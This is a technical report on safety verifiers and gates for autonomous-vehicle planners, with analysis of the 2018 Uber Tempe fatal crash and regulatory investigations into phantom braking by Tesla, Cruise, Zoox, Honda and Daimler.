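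On recordings from Las Vegas, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. These rates measure how well it reproduces the rule-based scores, not how well it predicts real crashes. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested three worst-case checks, which consider every movement that a missed vehicle could physically make. These checks caught 92% to 99% of the critical cases, and SPARQ caught 92%. But only 23% to 35% of the cases that the worst-case checks classed as critical were critical, compared with 72% for SPARQ. A check with that many false alarms can reject every available plan and halt the car.

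In one example, another vehicle and a kerb left little room, and SPARQ suggested driving off the road to get round a missed vehicle. The worst-case check allowed only a complete stop. A gate based on unusualness would probably also have flagged the off-road manoeuvre, even though it avoided a collision.

### What the car does after a rejection

In *AutoAgent0*, a verifier checks the learned planner's proposals and also any recovery manoeuvre that would replace them. It calculates

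score = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

and rejects a trajectory that scores below 0.43. N is zero if the verifier predicts a collision, and P is zero if the car would come too close in time to hitting a pedestrian. D is 1 if the path ends in a traffic or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. T, E and L, each between 0 and 1, measure time to collision, progress and lane keeping. A car that waits behind an obstacle makes no progress but still scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. The score contains no penalty for hard braking or jerk.

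The developers added the parts of the system one at a time and ran each version on 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards.

| System | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the verifier | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With corrected perception as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With verified recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

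The verifier alone prevented most collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because braking was the car's only option when its plans failed the check. In the full system, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, changing lane or reversing. Software then works out the details, and the car carries out the manoeuvre only if the verifier accepts it. The full system raised the success rate but also increased collisions, because driving round an obstacle is riskier than stopping behind it.

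A stricter threshold makes the system more likely to stop. On 34 routes, the full system had two collisions and two timeouts at a threshold of 0.43, and no collisions but 12 timeouts at 0.84.

The verifier can also reject a correct emergency stop because of its braking limit. Before checking a plan, it recalculates the car's progress with braking capped at 4.0 m/s², so it treats a plan to brake at 7 m/s² as one to brake at 4 m/s². If the pedestrian has stopped in the lane 28.6 m ahead, it predicts a collision after 1.7 seconds and rejects a stop that would have worked. The car then falls back on braking, so the result depends on how hard it brakes. A consequence check can therefore repeat the main error of a z-score gate if its physical limits are too low.

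### Time needed for a verdict

Some checks run fast enough to use in every planning cycle. Farid and colleagues report that their detector takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, because it reuses costs the planner has already calculated. SPARQ rates about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds. The verifier in *AutoAgent0* takes a median of 79 milliseconds for a batch of plans and 12 milliseconds for a single plan.

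The recovery manoeuvres take much longer, because the median wait for the vision-language model was 4.2 seconds. The simulator paused the traffic during each request, but on the road a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 84 m in that time. As *AutoAgent0* acknowledges, the success rates therefore do not show that the recovery system could handle an emergency in real time.

Checks also need predictable timing. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor from the Technical University of Munich that runs on a separate real-time processor. On an 800 MHz automotive processor, it took 1.10 milliseconds per trajectory on average and 1.20 at worst. A desktop computer was faster on average, at 0.17 milliseconds, but took up to 1.53.

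The supervisor also issues a negative verdict if no new trajectory arrives within a set time. A check on the trajectory's attributes cannot detect this fault, because there is no new trajectory to check.

However, the version that Moller and colleagues tested does not yet predict consequences. It checks acceleration, curvature and yaw rate against physical limits, and adds up penalties for leaving the reference path, deviating from a target speed and accelerating hard. It has no obstacle check or fallback, and the test used recorded trajectories.

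The planned obstacle cost could also favour the wrong plan. It adds 1/(distance² + ε) for every point on the trajectory, where ε is a small constant. If the car stops 1 m short of a pedestrian and waits for two seconds, with a point every tenth of a second, the waiting alone adds nearly 20. If the car instead drives straight through the pedestrian at 20 m/s, its points are 2 m apart, and the whole pass adds only about 2.5 when the two nearest points lie 1 m on either side of the pedestrian. The supervisor would need the separate planned overlap check, because this cost measures time spent near a person rather than whether the car hits them.

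### Plans that contradict an intention

Two systems from 2026 check for contradictions instead of simulating a collision. In *Gating Before Commitment*, Xu and Sankar (2026) use a small language model to label another vehicle's intention as yielding, blocking, merging, passing or uncertain. A fixed table then gives a number d, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the label conflicts with the car's planned manoeuvre. The score is (1 − c) + d, where c is the model's confidence, and the software averages this score over successive cycles. If the average reaches 0.35, the gate suppresses sideways corrections and returns the path to the centre of the lane.

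The main test replays a real crash on a rural road, in which a car passed an oncoming pickup, crossed the centre line, left the road and rolled over. Xu and Sankar did not have the car's own planner, so they used a substitute that reproduced the departure. The car left its road corridor in all ten replays without the gate and in none with it. The gate acted 68 milliseconds after the drift began and 166 milliseconds before the car would have left the corridor. The software makes the same decisions in every replay, so the ten runs amount to one case. A simple check that the path stayed inside the corridor gave a warning 134 milliseconds earlier, but it could not change the plan in the test.

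Xu and Sankar also replayed four clips of other crashes. The gate fired before the drift began in three of them and 1.1 seconds late in the fourth. It did not keep the car in the corridor in any clip, because the car had already reached the edge when the gate fired.

In normal city driving, the gate fired falsely twice in 5.86 minutes, which is 0.34 times a minute or about 20 times an hour. With only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 74 an hour. The city scenes contained no conflicts, and they had only two decisions a second, which makes the averaged score slower to reach the threshold. On motorway recordings, the gate fired 60 times in 8 minutes, or 7.5 times a minute. The lane software looks for a yellow centre line, which these roads did not have, and it found the lane in only 4.5% of frames. In 44 of the 60 cases, the model had labelled a vehicle in dense traffic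 as blocking, while the forecast of its motion was ambiguous.

An earlier version fired nine times in the same city scenes. Each time, the model's output was "uncertain", which the table counted as half a conflict. Xu and Sankar changed this so that an uncertain output adds no conflict and cannot trigger the gate on its own.

The language model added little in a comparison on recorded traffic with 394 conflicts and 1,863 other cases. At the same false-positive rate of 9.3%, a simple rule that flagged predicted lane crossings caught 80% of the conflicts, while the full score caught 23%. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers used sideways motion to define some of the conflicts.

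In the main replay, the gate fired because the car was crossing the lane while the model inferred that the other vehicle was passing. A correct evasive swerve also crosses a lane line, so it could produce the same combination, and neither false-alarm test was designed to include such a case.

The monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* that account for the lanes rate how well a plan agrees with the driving model's written reasons, from 1 to 5. When they flagged only plans with the lowest rating, 77% to 88% of their flags were correct, but they caught only 27% to 42% of the inconsistencies. When they flagged every plan rated 4 or lower, they caught at least 88% of the inconsistencies, but no more than 46% of their flags were correct. The paper suggests the strict setting for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loose one for minor responses, such as logging the plan for review,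 which follows the cost rule described earlier.

A plan can match its written reasons and still be unsafe, as two of the nine unsafe plans in the test did. If the model overlooked the pedestrian, it might write that the road was clear and hold its speed, which would be consistent. Of the 26 inconsistent plans, 19 were safe. The test also left out 50 of the original 150 cases whose written reasons were unreliable, usually because they described the scene wrongly. A monitor in a car would have to recognise such cases by itself.

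### Requiring several flags in a row

A persistence rule makes a gate wait until a warning has lasted for several decisions before acting. *Drive the Thoughts* tests such a rule on 92 plans, 25 of which are inconsistent with their reasons. The counts below are calculated from its published rates.

| Rule | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 22 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
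| Two in a row | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Three in a row | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of inconsistencies caught. Requiring a second flag removed 14 of the 16 false flags but also seven correct ones. Requiring a third removed four more correct flags and no false ones.

Requiring a second flag helped because the language model's ratings vary between nearly identical plans, and a random error often disappears at the next decision. A z-score gate has no such randomness, so its second and third flags would almost always follow the first. Persistence rules therefore remove intermittent errors, but not errors built into the gate's definition of a fault.

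They suit slow faults because a short wait does little harm. If a planner lets the car drift towards the edge of its lane at 0.3 m/s, waiting two more decisions, or 0.2 seconds, allows another 6 cm of drift. In an emergency, the same wait takes the car 4 m closer to the pedestrian and raises the braking it needs from 7 to 8.1 m/s².

A persistence rule can also miss an emergency. *AutoAgent0* describes a simulated run in which a monitor of the planner's uncertainty could act only after giving a warning in three consecutive updates. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian in its lane. In the same scene, the RSS check prevented the collision.

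A check that predicts collisions already uses distance and speed, so it could wait for a second or third flag only when there is room, as suggested earlier. If the pedestrian is 80 m away and the car can brake at 9.8 m/s², the check has about three seconds to wait before the car must brake. At 28.6 m it has only 0.4 seconds, which must also cover sensor and brake delays, so it should act on the first flag.

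### The checker's own view of the scene

If a consequence check uses the planner's list of obstacles, it will miss any pedestrian that the planner's perception missed. The check needs a separate source of information, which will also make errors. *AutoAgent0* uses a separate detector, and replacing its output with the simulator's exact data raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%. SPARQ depends on a perception monitor to report the missed road user, and in the tests that report gave the vehicle's true state.

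Engineers keep checkers simple so that they can verify them, but a simple checker usually has a coarser view of the scene. It might divide the road into 0.5 m squares and treat a square as occupied if an obstacle touches any part of it. A 2.4 m gap between two parked vans could then appear only 1.5 m wide, and the checker would reject a safe path through it for a car 1.8 m wide. A study at Mälardalen University in Sweden found that checkers with a coarser view reject safe trajectories. The problem is worst for a swerve through a narrow gap, where the planner may have no other safe option.

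A check can also be coarse because it ignores the plan. *Drive the Thoughts* includes a rule that raises an alarm if any road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe plans and 33 of the 91 safe ones. At 20 m/s this area extends 40 m ahead, so the rule would flag both the emergency stop for the pedestrian and a plan to drive on.

In their work on an architecture called certified control, Jackson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argue more broadly that it is impractical to build an independent interlock (a safety device that can override the planner) with few enough false positives. Judging whether a path is safe takes complex perception software, which is hard to verify, while a simpler interlock would intervene too often.

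The experiments partly support this argument. If its false-positive rate of 8.1% per plan held on the road, SPARQ would reject about 2,900 safe plans an hour from a planner making ten decisions a second. The real rate should be lower because the researchers put a perception failure into every test scene. Even so, the gate by Xu and Sankar fired falsely about 20 times an hour in quiet city scenes.

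An interlock can tolerate frequent rejections if another verified plan is ready. With its default threshold, the verifier in *AutoAgent0* rejected the chosen plan in 1.1% of control steps on the 34 routes, or about 13 times a minute at 20 steps a second, yet the car completed 88% of the routes successfully. But the system's recovery planning is still too slow for emergencies. The checking layer in *SafetyNet* greatly reduced collisions in simulation, even though its fallback often had to take over on the road.

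The MIT group's own approach moves the difficult work back to the planner's side. The main software assembles evidence that its plan is safe, called a certificate, and a small monitor checks only that evidence. For example, the main software can select lidar readings that show the lane ahead is clear. The monitor then only has to confirm that the readings are genuine and cover enough of the lane, without recognising vehicles or people.

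This kind of certificate is easier to supply for an emergency stop than for normal driving. A plan to stop within 28.6 m needs evidence about only that stretch of road, while a plan to hold 20 m/s needs evidence about the road well beyond the pedestrian. If rain or spray prevents the software from assembling a certificate and the monitor responds by braking, the car will sometimes stop needlessly.

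## The Tempe crash of 2018, in which emergency braking was held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 SUV with an operator behind the wheel. Its software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

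### Uber's rule for emergencies

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the hazard remained after that second, the car braked up to those limits if doing so could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake at its maximum just to make a collision less severe.

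The rule that held back braking in the Tempe crash used a fixed range with a delay. It had no threshold in standard deviations, so the crash does not test a z-score gate. The rule was based on how much braking the scene required, not on how unusual a plan was. A 3 SD gate with the same delay would have held back much gentler braking.

The jerk limit made far more situations count as emergencies. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop if its deceleration can rise by only 5 m/s² each second, instead of the 28.6 m in the running example. A person who appeared 35 m ahead would therefore have triggered the hold, although braking at a constant 5.7 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

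The hold also made it unlikely that the car would brake hard afterwards. If an obstacle stayed in the way, a stop that exceeded the limits at the start of the hold would exceed them by more a second later, when the car was up to 20 m closer. Read literally, the rule allowed hard braking after a hold only if the hazard had become less severe, for example because the vehicle ahead had sped up. If a pedestrian stayed in the lane, the hold could end with a new path around her, a takeover by the operator, or the alert and gradual slowdown.

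### The last six seconds

The table combines the speeds and classifications the car logged. The Board gives the first distance, and the others are calculated from the logged speeds.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance | How the software classified Herzberg | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | 107 m | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | about 100 m | Unknown object, stationary | Nothing |
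| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | about 80 to 52 m | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Nothing |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | 48 m | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | 28 m | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | 22 m | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began the one-second hold |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | 3.5 m | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded the alert, planned a gradual slowdown |
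| 0 s | 17.4 m/s | 0 m | | |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators sometimes encountered such pedestrians and trained for them.

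With a correct prediction, the car would not have held back its braking. A constant deceleration of about 4 m/s², starting 2.5 seconds before impact, would have stopped it in time. Even with the jerk limit, the car needed only about 42 m to stop, and 48 m was available.

The situation 1.5 seconds before impact was almost identical to this report's running example. The car was travelling at 19.6 m/s, 28 m from a pedestrian, and needed to brake at 6.8 m/s² to stop in time. The software instead planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that path was no longer possible, the braking needed had risen to 8.4 m/s², and the hold on emergency braking began. The car slowed a little during the hold, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. When the hold ended, stopping in time would have required about 46 m/s², nearly five times the acceleration due to gravity.

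The operator began steering 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), which covered the Board's preliminary findings, reported that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report, however, records an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of use.

### A calculation of the impact speed without the hold

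The Board does not estimate how fast Uber's car would have been travelling if it had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, so the speeds below are calculated, except for the first, which the car logged. The calculations start 22.3 m from the point of impact, with the car at 19.3 m/s and already slowing at about 1 m/s². They assume that the brakes respond at once and that Herzberg is still in the car's path when it arrives.

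| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Hold, then gradual slowdown (what happened) | 63 km/h (39 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 35 km/h (22 mph) |
| 7 m/s² at once, with no jerk limit | 28 km/h (18 mph) |
| 9.0 m/s² at once, the most the car could achieve on that road | 0 (stops 1.6 m short) |

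Braking at 7 m/s² without a jerk limit would have cut the impact speed by about 35 km/h. The jerk limit alone would have made that reduction 22 km/h smaller. Its effect could be larger, because the car with the jerk limit would have hit her at 56 km/h if its deceleration had to build up from zero. A brake lag of a tenth of a second would raise the impact speed without a jerk limit from 28 to 34 km/h, and the car braking at 9.0 m/s² would no longer stop in time.

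Removing the hold alone would have made little difference. Avoiding the collision already required braking at more than 7 m/s², so the software would have gone straight to the alert and gradual slowdown. To reach any of the calculated speeds, Uber would also have had to drop its rule against braking hard when doing so could only make an impact less severe.

The difference in speed greatly affects a pedestrian's risk of death. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated that risk using 202 crashes involving people aged 16 or over. It was 10% at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h, which implies about a third at the actual impact speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the study, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), gives a 1% risk of death at 32 km/h, but an 18%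 risk of serious injury. These are averages, and the risk for one person hit by an SUV could be quite different.

Two early estimates used the preliminary figure of 1.3 seconds instead of 1.2. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (Templeton, 2018) gives the remaining distance as 22 m, about the stopping distance for hard braking at 38 mph, so the car would have barely touched her or stopped just short. That agrees with the last row of the table. In *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory), the engineer Todd Humphreys estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in that time. But because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, it would still have been several metres away after 1.3 seconds and would have slowed further before reaching her.

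The Board does report simulations of other systems. Volvo modelled how the XC90's own emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's software was driving, would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car would have avoided a collision in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In the 17, the slower car gave her time to walk out of its path, which the calculation above leaves out. Braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, in which she might have moved about another half a metre. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its model has some support from a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard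 XC90. The car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### Uber's reason for the hold

Uber told the Board that it feared its unfinished software would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, gives some grounds for this concern. It lists 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which Uber's cars were driving themselves. Other vehicles struck the test car in 33 of them, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes, which are more likely when a car brakes without visible cause.

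The list does not give the number of rear-end crashes that followed hard braking, though. It would also include a driver who ran into a test car waiting at a red light. In the other four incidents, a test car hit a bollard, an operator steered into a parked car while avoiding an oncoming vehicle, and passing pedestrians damaged two stationary cars. The software had not driven a car into a person in any of the 37 incidents, so Uber's record had many examples of the rear-end crashes that the hold might prevent, but no example of the collisions with people that it might cause.

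Templeton explains the decision sympathetically, arguing that a car that brakes hard for phantom objects even a few times a day is frightening and dangerous to ride in, so hard braking needs more certainty than soft braking. Templeton also argues that false detections become rare when an obstacle is very close, and that the software should have braked hard when it was fairly sure someone was in front of the car. This is close to the cost rule described earlier.

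The Board accepted that a brief hold could be technically reasonable in a system under development, since false alarms were to be expected. It objected to combining the hold with not braking when a crash was unavoidable. Its formal finding concerns only the lack of braking in unavoidable crashes, which it said increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The one-second hold made sense only if the operator was ready to brake, because it was too short for a distracted operator to react. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time, and so would probably not have needed the software's help. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before impact and needed nearly all of that second to begin steering. Uber's software gave no alert when the hold began, but an alert then would have given her only about 0.2 seconds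 more.

One death is not enough to tell whether the hold did more harm than good across the fleet. That requires counts of the needless hard stops it prevented and the justified ones it delayed, and the Board published neither. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the number of holds on those trips is also unpublished.

### The causes the Board named

The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The Board also blamed Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

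The Board also attributed the crash in part to Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and to Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Uber had also stopped using a second operator about five months before the crash, after installing a tablet that simplified the note-taking part of the job. It rarely reviewed recordings from its inward-facing cameras. The Volvo emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems.

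The hold was one of several safeguards that failed or were missing, and an attentive operator or a correct classification would probably have prevented the crash despite it. But once the software detected the danger, the hold and its rules kept the car from braking hard.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It shortened the hold in stages and then removed it. The new software would brake hard even if that could only soften an impact. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the calculation above, that change alone would have reduced the impact speed from 50 to 35 km/h. The new software also kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

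Volvo's emergency braking stayed on during automated driving after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority. Uber also put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software in a simulation. The software correctly classified Herzberg at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Stopping from 20 m/s within about 80 m takes a deceleration of only 2.5 m/s², so the improvement came from earlier recognition, and the simulation did not test the new emergency rules.

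Uber told the Board that false alarms and needless hard braking had not increased after it removed the hold. This is limited evidence that the delay was not essential. Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), where a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m and seldom needs to brake hard for anything far away. It had also changed its perception software, so its results do not separate the effect of removing the hold from that of better detection. Tests at the 45 mph (72 km/h) allowed in Tempe would have been more informative. Another developer has since bought Uber's self-driving unit, and the Board closed its safety recommendation to the company in April 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

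## What vehicles in service show about needless braking and stopping

Uber held back emergency braking because it feared its cars would brake for hazards that did not exist. Cars from many other companies have braked this way on public roads, and regulators have collected thousands of reports of it. A planner gate can prevent or cause such braking, but no investigation described here traced an event to a gate.

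### Tesla's unexpected slowdowns

In February 2022 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla cars that slowed sharply on clear roads while drivers were using adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), lists 354 complaints and covers about 416,000 cars. By May the agency had 758 reports, according to its letter asking Tesla for data (NHTSA, 2022).

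NHTSA's closing report of 29 June, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It gives the opening count as 314 and does not explain the difference from 354. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 300.

In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. That is an average deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s², and losing 15 mph in two seconds takes 3.4 m/s². In the running example, a gate at 3 SD blocks any braking harder than 2.4 m/s², so it would have prevented many of these slowdowns but not the mildest. It would also have blocked braking at 3.4 m/s² for a real vehicle. Drivers typically overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. They could see whether the road was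 clear, which a z-score gate does not check.

NHTSA closed the case because the hazard to drivers appeared low. It identified no collisions, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop. It also found that the slowdowns did not shorten the gap to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision. Whether a slowdown does so depends on how closely the other driver follows. If a car loses 20 mph evenly over three seconds, a follower who holds speed gets about 13 m closer. A follower who started 60 m back, which is two seconds at 30 m/s, still has plenty of room, but one who started 20 m back has less than 7 m left and about three-quarters of a second before impact.

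Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, but reports more than doubled between February and May that year, possibly because owners were reporting older events. Publicity also affected the count, since complaints rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Fading publicity could explain part of the later decline, but a drop from hundreds of reports to three probably also reflects a real improvement. NHTSA states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

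The slowdowns came from cruise control, not from automatic emergency braking, a separate system that monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on and warns the driver when it acts. Tesla could therefore reduce them without weakening emergency braking. In a car where one planner issues both gentle and emergency braking, a limit on the planner's output affects both.

### Hard braking at Cruise and Zoox

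In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after other vehicles rear-ended its cars in three crashes. *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA's closing report, analyses 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's software. It selected these events by thresholds such as deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

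A gate with the same thresholds would have flagged all 7,632 events. Even if blocking them had prevented all 10 crashes, the gate would have done more harm than good if more than 10 of the blocked stops, or about one in 760, had been preventing a crash of similar severity. NHTSA does not give the number of justified stops, but in city traffic their share could easily exceed one in 760.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 cars and gives three causes of the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors could lose precision at that range, or the software could react wrongly to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related, and NHTSA identified ten. Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion, and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less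 often than human drivers. Outsiders cannot check that comparison because the report does not give the figures or name the data on human drivers. Cruise's remedy was to improve perception, prediction and planning, and the report does not mention a limit on braking.

Needless braking is particularly dangerous for a cyclist close behind. Suppose a cyclist follows 5 m behind a car, both travelling at 7 m/s (25 km/h), and the car brakes at 5 m/s². If the cyclist takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the bicycle hits the stationary car at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

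The case against Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was similar. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers 258 vehicles and four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, with injuries in three. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the cars could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox said its software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". A gate that used the same forecasts as the planner would approve the needless stop. Zoox had updated all the affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall.

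### Emergency braking in ordinary cars and trucks

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars and trucks also sometimes reacts to hazards that are not there, and the US regulator has investigated several manufacturers.

The largest of these cases covers almost 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. When NHTSA upgraded its inquiry in April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints, including 31 of alleged crashes and 50 of alleged injuries. Reports from Honda and other sources brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called it normal operation. A fault that appears only in a rare combination of road and light would be hard to reproduce on a test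 drive.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second inquiry, which covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles, with 475 reports and three crashes.

In April 2026 a jury found for Honda in an eight-year lawsuit by CR-V and Accord owners over phantom braking. According to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*, Honda accepted that the system was not flawless but argued that imperfection alone is not a legal defect. The jury decided whether Honda was liable, not how often the system brakes needlessly. The Miami Herald (2026) notes that owners can switch the system off with a button. Doing so removes justified braking along with needless braking, as would a gate that blocked every emergency stop.

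Heavy trucks have the more serious record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose braking systems may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly. The Brake Report's *NHTSA expands probe into Daimler Trucks automatic emergency braking errors* cites 347 reports, with 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death.

In France, eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint alleging that cars with automatic emergency braking stopped without warning. One described a sudden stop on a motorway at 100 km/h. Topalidou (2026) reports in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* that the Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

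### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can injure people inside a car even when nothing hits it. The news site TechCrunch obtained injury data that employers had submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and found whiplash, sprains and other injuries among people testing Waymo and Zoox vehicles. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

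According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. An unexplained hard stop in Phoenix kept one driver off work for over 150 days, and at least two other times a car braked sharply without an evident cause. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

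Some stops followed what the companies' drivers call a "nogo" event, in which an internal problem shuts the automated system down completely. Of all these cases, these are the closest to a gate whose fallback is to stop at once. The vehicle may have had nothing in front of it, and the stop itself caused the harm. An abrupt fallback can therefore cause harm even with nothing ahead, although a gentler one would take longer to stop the car if the fault were dangerous.

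Other injuries came from braking that was probably correct. According to SlashGear, one test driver missed 175 days of work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. A gate that blocked the stop would have prevented the driver's injury but endangered the children. Employers record injuries from correct and needless braking in the same way, so the injury total does not measure needless braking.

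Injuries also rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles in new cities, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. The counts alone therefore cannot show whether the software became rougher. Waymo cited tens of millions of miles driven with human operators, but that total is not limited to 2025 or to Transdev's drivers, so it cannot be used to calculate a valid rate from the 11 injuries. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

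### Cars that stop on freeways

A car that stops in its lane remains a hazard until someone moves it, while one that brakes briefly and drives on is a hazard for only a few seconds. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* described two crashes from October 2025, each of which killed a driver. In Mesa, Arizona, a pickup struck a Tesla that had stopped in the middle of a freeway at 3 am. In Seminole County, Florida, another vehicle hit a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped in a centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9:25 pm.

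The website Electrek linked the crashes to Tesla's software by matching them with redacted reports suggesting that a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. That doesn't establish why the cars stopped, because the reports could have been the same whether the software braked, the driver braked or fell ill, or the car had a mechanical fault. The Florida car was also too old to be covered by NHTSA's closed inquiry, in which cars typically slowed and then carried on.

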